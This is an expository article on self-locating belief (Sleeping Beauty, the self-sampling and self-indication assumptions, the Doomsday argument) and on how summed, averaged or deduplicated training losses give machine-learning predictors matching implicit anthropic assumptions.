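# Anthropic assumptions in the predictions of trained AI systems

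## Self-locating belief and the rival rules for it

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what a reasoner may conclude from the fact that it exists and occupies a particular place in the world. The term comes from the "anthropic principle" in cosmology and is unrelated to the company Anthropic. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, begins with selection effects. A net with a wide mesh catches only large fish, so a catch of large fish is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Evidence is filtered in a similar way because someone must exist to observe it. However rare life is, all observers will find that it arose on their own planet, because barren planets have no observers.

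*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, describes the subject more broadly. A reasoner has to assign credences (degrees of belief) to hypotheses about what the world is like and about which observer it is in that world, and at what time. Beliefs of the second kind are called self-locating. For example, a traveller who has lost count of the days may know everything in the almanac and still not know that today is Friday. This uncertainty usually causes no problems for the traveller's other beliefs. But when the hypotheses about the world imply different numbers of observers, the reasoner needs a rule, called an anthropic assumption, for weighing the fact that it is one of them.

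AI systems that predict text or events face the same question. A language model's input does not always settle what year it is, whether the user is real, or how many copies of the model are processing the same input. The model still outputs definite probabilities, and these fit some rules for self-locating belief better than others. Identifying which rules fit better requires stating them exactly.

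### The Sleeping Beauty problem

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gave philosophers their standard test case. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

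Elga answers 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two situations belong to the same world and feel exactly alike. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers have to wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin afterwards, and her credence would then concern a fair coin that has not been tossed yet. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. This makes all three situations equally likely, so each gets 1/3.

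Counting awakenings also supports an answer of about one third. Scientific American's *Why the ‘Sleeping Beauty Problem’ Is Keeping Mathematicians Awake* gives an example of 100 tosses with 48 heads and 52 tails. They produce 152 awakenings, and 48 of those, about 32%, follow heads.

The philosopher David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reconstructs his argument: only new relevant evidence should change a credence, and waking gives Beauty no new evidence about the coin, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake. Elga agrees that she receives no new information, but he thinks the problem shows that a rational person can change her credence without any, once her own position in time becomes relevant to the question.

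Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, ordinary updating raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. A third group, the double halfers, avoid this by keeping the credence at 1/2 before and after she learns the day. Ackermans counts most published positions as thirder. There is still no consensus after more than 100 technical papers on the puzzle.

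### Three rules, two formulas

Each answer comes from a general rule. Let w be a possible world, meaning a complete description of how things are apart from your own place in it, and let P(w) be its prior probability. N_c(w) is the number of observers in w who share your evidence c. N_R(w) is the number of observers in w who belong to your reference class, the set you treat yourself as a random member of. An "observer" can be a single moment of observation, so Beauty's two awakenings after tails count as two observers.

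Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if chance had picked you from the reference class in the actual world. Each world then has the weight

P(w) · N_c(w) / N_R(w).

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if chance had picked you from all possible observers. The weight is

P(w) · N_c(w).

Dividing each world's weight by the sum of the weights over all worlds gives that world's probability. Within a world w, you split your credence equally among the N_c(w) places you might occupy.

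Bostrom introduces SIA as an addition to SSA. Under SIA, the fact that you exist is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. SIA multiplies a world's prior by its number of observers, N_R(w), which cancels the same number in the denominator of SSA. The reference class therefore drops out, and there is no need to decide who belongs to it.

Double halfing is SSA with a reference class of exactly the observers who share your evidence. N_R(w) then equals N_c(w), so their ratio is 1 in every world that contains at least one such observer, and those worlds keep their prior weight. Worlds with no such observer get zero weight.

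If the SSA reference class is all of Beauty's awakenings in the experiment, as in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), the weights for heads and tails are as follows.

| Rule | Weights on waking | Credence in heads | Weights on learning "Monday" | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 · 1/1 and 1/2 · 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 · 1/1 and 1/2 · 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/2 · 1 and 1/2 · 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 · 1 and 1/2 · 1 | 1/2 |
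| Double halfing | 1/2 · 1/1 and 1/2 · 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 · 1/1 and 1/2 · 1/1 | 1/2 |

When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she can rule out the Tuesday awakening. Under SSA that awakening stays in the reference class, so only one of the two awakenings in the tails world fits her evidence, and that world loses half its weight. Double halfing removes the Tuesday awakening from the reference class too, so the weights of heads and tails don't change.

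SIA multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the number of awakenings it implies, so a hypothesis that starts out improbable enough stays improbable. A popular objection to thirding leaves out the priors. Scientific American describes a race between Usain Bolt and Taylor Swift in which Beauty wakes once if Bolt wins and 30 times if Swift does, and concludes that a thirder would have to bet on Swift. But if Swift's chance of winning is one in a million, SIA raises it only to about 30 in a million, and Bolt remains the overwhelming favourite.

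### Doomsday: the price of SSA

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie first published it. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw a ball from one urn without knowing which, and the ball is number 7. If the two urns were equally likely before the draw, the probability that you drew from the small one is now 99.999%. The Doomsday argument replaces the balls with people and the numbers with their birth order.

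In an example from Bostrom, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and ordinary evidence about risks such as wars and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, and exactly one person has that rank under either hypothesis, so N_c is 1 in both cases. With all humans as the reference class, SSA divides 5% by 200 billion and 95% by 200 trillion. The resulting weights are in the ratio 50 to 0.95, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%.

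Leslie calls this a shift, not a prophecy. Someone who began with a probability of one in 100,000 for the smaller total would end at about 1%. The odds still rise by a factor of a thousand, without any facts about wars or asteroids.

SSA also changes the probabilities of events that are plainly matters of chance. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) describes a device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. With Bostrom's population figures, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95% before the generator has run. In one of Bostrom's cases, Adam and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. A child would lead to billions of descendants, so under SSA they can expect the deer to appear.

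Ćirković defends SSA against the charge that it makes the future act on the past. He argues that the probabilities describe what someone knows, and that no time-travel paradox arises because nothing about the later population could undo the earlier event. This answers the objection about causation, but not the complaint that 95% is the wrong probability to assign to an outcome of an honest random number generator.

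Bostrom's own reply is better. The argument works only if people in the far future belong to the same reference class as someone alive today. They may hold quite different beliefs, care about different questions and think with technologically altered brains, and rationality doesn't require anyone to include them. Without them, the shift disappears. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues in response that if a small population guarantees that I am early and a large one makes it unlikely, then finding myself early supports the small one, wherever I draw the boundary of the class. This is hard to resist for anyone who treats birth rank as ordinary evidence, but a double halfer doesn't treat it that way and so stays at 5%.

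Ackermans raises a different objection, this one to Lewis's version of SSA in the original puzzle. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream (one in which she knows she is dreaming) early on both days, whichever way the coin lands.

- During the dream nothing bears on the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2.
- Part of that 1/2 belongs to heads-and-Tuesday, since she dreams on that day too. Heads-and-Monday therefore has some value x below 1/2.
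- When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads becomes x / (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2.
- If Monday and Tuesday are equally likely in the dream and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

A halfer can insist that Beauty sleeps without dreams, a defence Ackermans considers at length. Even if it succeeds, the halfer must accept that Beauty's confidence about the coin would depend on whether she had been dreaming before she woke.

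### The Presumptuous Philosopher: the price of SIA

SIA removes the Doomsday shift. Exactly one person has your birth rank under each hypothesis, so the weights stay at 5% and 95%. SIA's drawback is that it favors hypotheses with more people when you don't know your rank.

Bostrom imagines that physicists have narrowed the field to two equally well-supported theories. The first implies a cosmos with a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies one with a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher says it is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the philosopher is right, provided the extra observers share our evidence, so that for all we know we might be among them. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a million to one,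 the philosopher would still consider the second a million times more likely.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale if a machine creates a million people with probability 1/1000 and one person otherwise. Under SIA, someone who wakes in the dark knowing only this should be 99.9% sure that the machine created a million people. Bostrom finds that absurd, because nothing the person sees is evidence against being the only one.

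Ćirković adds an objection to SIA from astronomy. If we count only observers within our event horizon (the boundary beyond which no signal can ever reach us), SIA should lead us to expect no such horizon, but observations since 1998 indicate that there is one. The objection depends on this counting rule, which a defender of SIA need not accept.

Bostrom sees no relevant difference between the Presumptuous Philosopher case and the small coin-toss cases, and he concludes that SIA fails in both. A defender of SIA can equally start from the same premise and conclude that SIA holds in both. Anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 because tails brings two awakenings already weights outcomes by the number of awakenings, and needs a reason to stop doing so when the numbers get large. Carlsmith, who defends SIA over SSA, says we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion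 even though it is counterintuitive.

SSA also faces a version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. In this version, we know that we live at the centre of the cosmos, and the second theory adds its extra observers only elsewhere. N_c is then the same on both theories, so SIA favours neither. SSA, with all observers in the reference class, favours the smaller cosmos by a trillion to one. Both rules can therefore produce extreme confidence about cosmology without empirical investigation, though in different circumstances, so this problem is a poor reason to prefer SSA to SIA.

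### Who belongs in the reference class?

Double halfing discards evidence that almost everyone would want to use, although it gives a modest answer in every case so far. Bostrom imagines two equally probable theories about three men in separate rooms. On the first, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You are one of the men, and your beard is black. Surely this supports the first theory, and both SIA and SSA with all three men in the reference class raise its probability to 2/3. Double halfing leaves it at 1/2, because each theory implies that at least one man has your evidence.

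Cosmology has the same structure as the three-room example. In a large enough universe, for any possible evidence, some deluded observer will have it, if only through a random fluctuation of matter. Every theory of such a universe therefore predicts that someone has our measurements, so under double halfing the measurements cannot favour one theory over another. Bostrom rejected the minimal reference class in 2002 for this reason.

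He later came closer to the double halfers, and Ackermans lists him among them. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* he argues that both standard answers are mistaken and proposes a hybrid. One objection is that the hybrid breaks the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. He replies that it only appears to, and that a closer look at how updating works when the evidence includes facts about one's own position shows this.

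Ackermans gives a numerical example against a related rule that some double halfers accept. Suppose you don't know which day of June it is, and I toss a coin. If it lands heads, you will die within five seconds unless it is June 1. You survive. Ordinary updating gives heads a probability of 1/31, since one heads case remains beside thirty tails cases. The related rule moves all the credence from the eliminated heads cases to the remaining one, so heads stays at 1/2, which would be a terrible result. Double halfing as defined above avoids it because the date of the toss is a fact about the world. There are therefore 60 possible worlds, your survival eliminates 29 of them, and the probability of heads is again 1/31.

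An observer using SSA with a wider reference class can learn from the beards, but someone has to decide how wide the class should be. Bostrom shows how this choice affects the probabilities with a coin toss. A man is created in Room 1 however the coin lands, and if it lands heads, something is also put in Room 2. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. If the thing in Room 2 would be another man, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/3. If it would be a rock, the probability is 1/2. Chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who know nothing of the experiment and, on Bostrom's list, superintelligent computers fall between these two cases.

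SSA's answer to Sleeping Beauty also depends on the reference class. If the class includes, besides her awakenings, n moments of observation that occur however the coin lands, such as Beauty's Sunday evening or moments in the lives of bystanders, SSA gives heads a probability of (n + 2) / (3n + 4) on waking. With n = 0 this is the halfer's 1/2. With n = 2 it is 2/5, Bostrom's figure for a class of all Beauty's own moments. With n = 100 it is 0.336, and as n grows it approaches 1/3. The credence in heads after learning that it is Monday also falls, from 2/3 towards 1/2. When n is large, SSA therefore gives nearly the same answers as SIA in this puzzle, and it differs noticeably from SIA only where the hypotheses change the number of background moments.

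*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* treats this dependence as a reason to dismiss the Doomsday argument, since the choice of reference class has no connection to factual beliefs and reflects an ethical judgement if it reflects anything. *Anthropic decision theory* builds on a similar idea by identifying the reference class with the people Beauty cares about. Bostrom argues in defence of SSA that prior probabilities are partly subjective too, and that science handles this by relying on conclusions that hold under any reasonable prior. He applies the same test to reference classes and concedes that the Doomsday argument fails it. This is a fair defence of SSA as a framework, but it also means that SSA gives no numerical prediction until a reference class is specified.

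### Trained predictors and implicit assumptions

Ackermans remarks in passing that philosophers often apply the norms of probabilistic reasoning to things that are never awake, such as artificial intelligence. The systems discussed here are trained predictors. A predictor is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible outcome. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the predictor on many examples and repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is higher when the predictor gave a lower probability to what happened. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the predictor gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 and 2.30 if it gave 1/10.

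The examples are the training data. The network's design and the training method make some functions easier to learn than others, and this bias acts as a prior. A language model's input is a text called the prompt, and the outcomes are the possible next words or pieces of words. Developers can also train a system to act by learning a policy, which gives the probability of each action for each observation. An episode is one complete run of a situation. Beauty's experiment is an episode with one or two awakenings and a prediction at each.

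Nobody writes SSA or SIA into a trained predictor, but in a case like Beauty's it still has to give some probability for heads. The predictor has an implicit anthropic assumption over a given range of situations if its probabilities match those that an anthropic rule gives from the same prior and evidence, whether or not anything inside the network represents the rule.

One answer is seldom enough to tell which rule a system follows. An answer of 1/2 on waking fits SSA and double halfing equally well, and only the answer after Beauty learns it is Monday distinguishes them. An answer of 1/3 might come from SIA, from SSA with many bystanders in the reference class, or from a predictor that has learned to expect a biased coin. A double halfer that expects heads a third of the time would answer 1/3 both on waking and on Monday, whereas SIA with a fair coin gives 1/2 on Monday. There is also an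 ongoing dispute over which answer makes Beauty's beliefs more accurate, and it depends on whether one counts errors per awakening or per toss.

The definition concerns predictions, but many systems also make choices and answer questions. A language model might give heads a probability of 1/3 at every simulated awakening and still bet as a halfer would, since its choice also depends on the stakes and on its method of deciding. If asked in conversation for the right answer, it might give Lewis's argument for 1/2, which it could have learned from published papers. A single system's predictions, choices and stated answers can therefore each match a different rule, so the claim that "the model is a thirder" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these was measured.

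## How a training loss weights repeated situations

Predictions are easier to analyse than choices or stated answers, because the loss determines which prediction is best. Suppose developers simulate Beauty's experiment 1,000 times and the coin lands heads in 500 episodes. The data contain 500 heads awakenings and 1,000 tails awakenings. At each awakening, the predictor receives a short text, the context, and outputs a probability p for heads. The training program scores p against the actual toss. Tuesday's context contains no trace of Monday, which has the same effect as the memory-erasing drug.

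The score is the negative logarithm introduced above, which practitioners call cross-entropy. If the context is the same every time, the predictor has to output the same p every time, and training can only look for the single value with the lowest loss. Let H be the total weight of the heads awakenings and T that of the tails awakenings. The loss is

−H ln p − T ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when p is H/(H + T), the weighted share of heads, because its slope is zero where H/p equals T/(1 − p). The predictor's anthropic assumption therefore depends on how much weight each awakening gets.

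### Summing, averaging and deduplicating

The simplest choice is to add up the loss over all awakenings. Each has weight 1, so the predictor learns 500/1,500, or 1/3.

Developers can instead average the loss within each episode before adding the episodes together. The two awakenings in a tails episode then count half each, so heads and tails each have a total weight of 500, and the predictor learns to give heads a probability of 1/2.

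They can also keep only one copy of each identical context per episode. Beauty's two tails awakenings look the same, so they delete one. This again gives weights of 500 and 500 and an answer of 1/2.

Averaging and deduplicating come apart once the contexts name the day. With a summed loss, "Monday" appears in 500 heads and 500 tails episodes, which gives 1/2. With averaging, each tails Monday still shares its episode with a Tuesday and keeps its weight of one half, so the weights are 500 and 250 and the answer is 2/3. Deduplication finds nothing to delete, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" are different texts, and the answer is 1/2. (On Tuesdays the coin has always landed tails, and all three methods teach the predictor to say so.)

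| Loss | Weights, no label | Heads | Weights, "Monday" | Heads | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 500 : 1,000 | 1/3 | 500 : 500 | 1/2 | SIA |
| Averaged per episode | 500 : 500 | 1/2 | 500 : 250 | 2/3 | SSA |
| Deduplicated per episode | 500 : 500 | 1/2 | 500 : 500 | 1/2 | Double halfing |

The match with the three rules is exact and holds for other experiments too. Over many episodes, world w occurs with frequency P(w) and contributes N_c(w) predictions with context c. Summing the losses gives w the weight P(w) · N_c(w), as SIA does. Averaging divides this weight by the number of predictions in the episode, as SSA does when its reference class is all of those predictions. Deduplicating instead divides the summed weight by N_c(w), which leaves P(w), as double halfing does. The derivation assumes plenty of data and a predictor flexible enough to fit it.

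A predictor that gives the wrong answer for its loss pays a modest price. These are the totals over the 1,000 episodes:

| Prediction for heads | Summed loss | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| No label: 1/3 (thirder) | 954.8 | 752.0 |
| No label: 1/2 (halfer) | 1,039.7 | 693.1 |
| "Monday": 1/2 (thirder) | 693.1 | 519.9 |
| "Monday": 2/3 (Lewis's halfer) | 752.0 | 477.4 |

Without labels, the halfer incurs an extra loss of 0.057 per awakening when losses are summed, and the thirder incurs an extra 0.059 per episode when they are averaged. Both are small compared with a typical loss of 0.69, but each pushes the model's predictions in the same direction on every pass through the data.

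*Sleeping Beauty: An Accuracy-Based Approach*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), proves that summing gives 1/3 and averaging gives 1/2 for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only cross-entropy. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

Averaging the loss over each text also reproduces the Doomsday argument, in a setting where anyone can check the answer. Suppose half the texts in a corpus are 100 words long, half are 10,000, and all of them open with the same sentence. At the seventh word, the predictor must estimate the probability that the text is short. With a summed loss, it learns 1/2. With an averaged loss, the seventh word has weight 1/100 in a short text and 1/10,000 in a long one, so the predictor learns a probability of about 99%, even though only half the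 texts are short.

### Batches and repetition

Developers usually update the parameters after each batch of examples, and often divide the batch's loss by the number of predictions it contains, which depends on how many coins landed tails. With one episode per batch, this is the averaged loss, and the predictor learns 1/2. The Alignment Forum post calculates the same quantity for a Beauty who goes through the experiment n times. The best answer is 5/12 when n is 2 and approaches 1/3 as n grows. The post's formula gives 0.349 when n is 10. The other episodes in a batch enlarge the reference class, much as the bystanders did earlier.

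Researchers disagree about whether repetition should count at all. Elga argued that the count of awakenings over many runs still matters when the experiment runs only once. *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains* (Tarłowski, 2025) disputes this. It models the endless series of awakenings as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The long-run share of heads awakenings is 1/3, but that share doesn't depend on how the chain started, so it cannot settle what happens at the start. By Tarłowski's formula, the first awakening in the series follows heads with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 3/8.

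That objection is fair when the argument is about a person who goes through the experiment once, but it has less force for a trained predictor. Training consists of repetition, and if nothing in the context indicates which repetition this is, the predictor learns the long-run share. It will then give the same answer in a case that occurs only once.

### When no two contexts are alike

Deduplication gives 1/2 only because Beauty's two tails awakenings are identical. Suppose each context also mentions some random detail, such as the position of a fly on the wall, with m equally likely values. A heads episode contains any given value with probability 1/m. A tails episode has two chances to contain it, so the probability is 2/m − 1/m². After deduplication, the predictor's answer on seeing that value is

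m / (3m − 1).

With m = 1 there is no detail and the answer is 1/2. With m = 2 it is 2/5, with m = 10 it is 0.345, and with m = 1,000 it is 0.3334. When m is 10, only about 50 of the 500 tails episodes in the 1,000 repeat a context, so deduplication deletes about 50 tails awakenings and leaves 950. With richer contexts it deletes almost nothing, and the deduplicated loss nearly equals the summed loss. The same holds for a network that learns to ignore the fly, because all the surviving examples still train it.

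Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes the same calculation as a principle of rationality. Under full non-indexical conditioning, you take into account that someone in the universe has all your memories, however trivial, but not that this someone is you. Neal points out that Beauty's awakenings would never be exactly alike, since her heart rate and blood sugar would differ and the fly might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. The chance that someone, at some time, has exactly the experience she is having now is about twice as high after tails, so she should give heads a probability of 1/3.

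This works only if the detail is rich. In one of Neal's examples, an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and yours come up heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. If you add your age, hair colour, school and opinion of rice pudding, it rises to 9.5%, the same as if you condition on having been recruited yourself. Three tosses are too few to pick out one person, so a second subject often has the same sequence, which makes no difference to whether some subject recorded it.

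*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* explains the arithmetic differently. If Beauty sees a random bit at each awakening, "she sees a 0 at some point" and "she sees a 1 at some point" can both be true after tails. The probabilities of what she might observe then add up to more than 1, so her credence in heads can fall below 1/2 whichever bit she sees. They add up to exactly 1 only when the two days are identical, and then her credence stays at 1/2.

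Neal supports 1/3 with two further stories. In the first, a Prince sleeps beside Beauty and also loses his memory of Monday, but he wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he sees that she is awake too, he should clearly give heads a probability of 1/3, since after heads he would find her awake only half the time. Beauty has the same information, and Neal sees no reason for her to disagree. In the second, a sailor has a child in each of two ports if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, he has a child only in the port listed first in a guidebook that nobody has read. A child of his who knows only this should give heads a probability of 1/3, and 1/2 after learning that the guidebook lists the child's own port first. This version involves no memory loss, and nobody would suppose that the two children live identical lives.

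The Prince example also shows a weakness of averaging. If his predictions belong to the same episode as Beauty's, a heads episode contains three predictions and a tails episode contains four. Beauty's predictions then have a total weight of 1/3 in a heads episode and 2/4 in a tails episode, so a predictor in her place learns 2/5 instead of 1/2, although nothing in her own situation has changed.

Neal's principle agrees with SIA only if it is unlikely that anyone with exactly your memories exists. In a universe large enough to contain many copies of you, one more makes no difference, and Neal restricts his argument to smaller universes. A predictor with a short context is in a similar position, because the opening words of an email recur constantly, whereas page three of a particular email thread may occur only once.

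### Length normalisation, deduplication and upsampling

Developers often choose between these losses for reasons unrelated to self-location. A language model makes one prediction per token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer has to decide whether a text of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100 or the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, illustrates the options with a text of five tokens whose average loss is 2.8 and a text of ten tokens whose average loss is 1.9. Averaging within each text first gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2, or 2.35, and each token of the short text counts twice as much as a token of the long one. Averaging over all fifteen tokens gives 2.2. Dividing each text's total loss by a fixed length of ten gives contributions of 1.4 and 1.9, with equal weight for every token.

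In the terms used here, averaging the loss within each text is SSA with the text as the reference class. Dividing by a fixed number weights situations only by their count of tokens, so it is SIA. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch lies between the two, and is very close to SIA if the batch is large. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, notes that its loss was normalised over each local batch and varied slightly with that batch's size.

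This choice became controversial in 2025 in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding its better answers. A popular method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, rewards those that score above the group's average, penalises the rest, and divides each answer's total loss by its length in tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting bias, in which a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that during training with this division, a small model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. Two methods published in 2025 changed this step. DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, and Dr. GRPO does not divide by answer length.

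Giving every token equal weight also creates a bias. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that the total weight of the right answers is then proportional to their average length, and likewise for the wrong ones. If wrong answers are longer, the penalties outweigh the rewards. They propose averaging over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each set. In one of their four comparisons, this raised final accuracy to 47.0%, from 44.8% with GRPO's rule and 43.6% with equal weight per token. Their claim of consistent improvement is too strong, because in another comparison equal weight per token reached the best peak accuracy, at 35.4% against 34.2% for their method. The choice of average can still visibly change a model's behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in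 the line of code that computes this average, one of which drifted towards concise answers while the other learned to ramble.

These experiments show that developers change the weights to improve accuracy or stability, and that doing so also changes an anthropic assumption. The experiments concern rewards for actions, not forecasts of a coin, so they do not show any model becoming a halfer or a thirder.

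Deduplicating a real corpus rarely works as neatly as described above. Suppose newspapers print every report of one kind of event twice and every report of another kind once. Deleting the reprints removes the imbalance, but only if the software detects them. Exact matching misses a reprint with a changed headline or date, as it does with the fly on the wall, so only a search for near-copies will find it. Deleting repeats across the entire corpus has a worse effect. If each record is just Beauty's context followed by the result, one heads record and one tails record survive, and the predictor learns 1/2 even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten.

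Upsampling means showing some examples more often than others, usually because developers consider them better. If they show every heads episode twice and sum the loss, the weights on heads and tails are 1,000 and 1,000 without a label, and 1,000 and 500 on "Monday". The predictor then gives heads a probability of 1/2 without a label and 2/3 on "Monday", the same as if they had shown every episode once and averaged the loss within each. We therefore can't tell from its outputs in these cases whether it follows SSA with a fair coin or SIA with a coin that lands heads two times in three.

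### The same dispute in philosophy

Philosophers have debated these weights for two decades in work on the accuracy of beliefs. Kierland and Monton's *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2003, final version 2005) measures a credence's inaccuracy by its squared distance from the truth (1 if the coin landed heads, 0 if not). Answering 1/3 minimizes Beauty's expected total inaccuracy over her awakenings (1/3, compared with 3/8 for answering 1/2), while answering 1/2 minimizes her expected average inaccuracy (1/4, compared with 5/18 for answering 1/3).

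The argument for minimizing total error is that Beauty should care about being wrong every time she holds an opinion. The argument for minimizing the average is that she should care only about her current opinion, and because she cannot tell which awakening this is, the average is her best estimate of that opinion's error. Kierland and Monton consider both goals permissible here, but not when the coin decides whether God creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth. In that case, they hold that she has no duty to reduce other people's errors, so she should minimize the average and answer 1/2.

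In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) argues that averaging is right for Sleeping Beauty as well. He asks which way of updating Beauty should adopt on Sunday, given that the resulting belief may occur once or twice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller is teleported to one moon or to two. Summing would have him wake up with a credence of 2/3 in two, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Summing would also have anyone who takes seriously a theory on which people constantly split, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, grow more confident in it every day. Schwarz also appeals to the Reflection principle, that your credence today should equal the credence you expect to have later. This will not persuade every thirder. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2016) notes that Elga regards Sleeping Beauty as a counterexample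 to that principle.

Schwarz also objects that if accuracy scores are positive, totals make it better to split into many people with poor beliefs than to remain one person with good beliefs, and the reverse if scores are negative. This doesn't affect training on a fixed data set, because adding a constant to the score of every prediction changes the total but not the p that minimises it. The objection would matter if a system's outputs could change how many predictions it later makes.

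Schwarz accepts that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports heads only to degree 1/3. In his view, someone who may lose information should also be guided by what they believed earlier, which raises her credence in heads to 1/2. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, his measure gives heads 2/3, even if she learns it the moment she wakes. Kierland and Monton say 1/2, because once she knows the day there is only one awakening to consider. The averaged and deduplicated losses differ about Monday in the same way.

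Ackermans replies that Schwarz's average depends on things that should not matter to Beauty. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase her memory on Monday night only after tails. In Lewis's version they erase it either way, so after heads she also wakes on Wednesday without her Monday memories. That awakening enters the average and lowers the recommended credence in heads to 1/3. In Elga's version, which adds an erasure on Tuesday, it is 3/7. Ackermans then imagines a million awakenings after tails, on all but two of which Beauty learns the day immediately. On the two ambiguous days, Schwarz's rule would make her 99.9998% sure of heads. A predictor trained with an averaged loss would learn the same number, because each tails awakening would have a weight of one in a million.

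Ackermans fixes the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores the answer of 1/2 in all three versions of the story. The deduplicated loss uses the same weights. On his account, Beauty still moves to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, because she updates her earlier credence. A predictor that is given "Monday" from the start has no earlier credence to update, and with the same weights it learns 1/2.

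Ackermans doesn't think the repair saves Lewis's position. If Beauty also cares on Sunday how accurate she will be after someone tells her the day, minimising her average squared error gives a credence on waking of about 0.42. Minimising the total gives 1/3 whether or not she counts those later errors. He adds that, from Sunday's point of view, it is hard to see why she should discount any of her future errors. This seems the strongest reason to sum errors, at least for a developer who will rely on every prediction. But a developer who acts only once per episode has a reason to average them.

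### Hypotheses that never vary

All of these results depend on the coin landing both ways in the data. Suppose developers toss one coin for the entire corpus, so that all 1,000 episodes have one awakening or all have two. Then none of the three losses teaches the predictor to answer 1/2 or 1/3. If training scores the predictor against the toss, it learns to predict the actual outcome with certainty. If training never reveals the toss, every answer gets the same loss.

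The size of the universe is like a coin toss whose result never appears in training. All the text in a corpus comes from one universe, and no document reveals the correct number of observers. SIA counts all of a theory's observers, whereas a summed loss counts only training examples, and observers in distant galaxies have contributed none. So a predictor can consistently give the thirder answer about coin tosses without favoring cosmological theories that have more observers, as the Presumptuous Philosopher does.

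Developers could simulate many small universes of different sizes, and a summed loss would then teach the predictor to favour the larger ones. Whether it would also favour larger sizes for the real universe depends on how it generalises, which the counts of situations in training do not determine. Similarly, Neal thinks his principle gives the right answer when two theories disagree about how densely observers fill the universe, but he draws no clear conclusion when they disagree about its size. A predictor's answer to such questions has to come from its prior or from what people have written about them.

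## How policies without memory are learned

In the examples so far, a coin toss fixed the number of awakenings, and no prediction could change it. An agent's actions, however, can change how many situations it faces. An agent that stops early faces fewer, so the weight each situation gets in training depends on the policy.

The agent has reason to wonder where it is only if it has imperfect recall, meaning it has lost information it once had. Beauty is an extreme case, because after tails she cannot tell her second awakening from her first. Game theorists call this absentmindedness.

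### Why software agents forget

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that imperfect recall deserves more attention in AI than it has had in economics, because software, unlike people, forgets according to rules that its designers know in advance. One of their examples is a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is, although privacy rules forbid it to store anything about that person.

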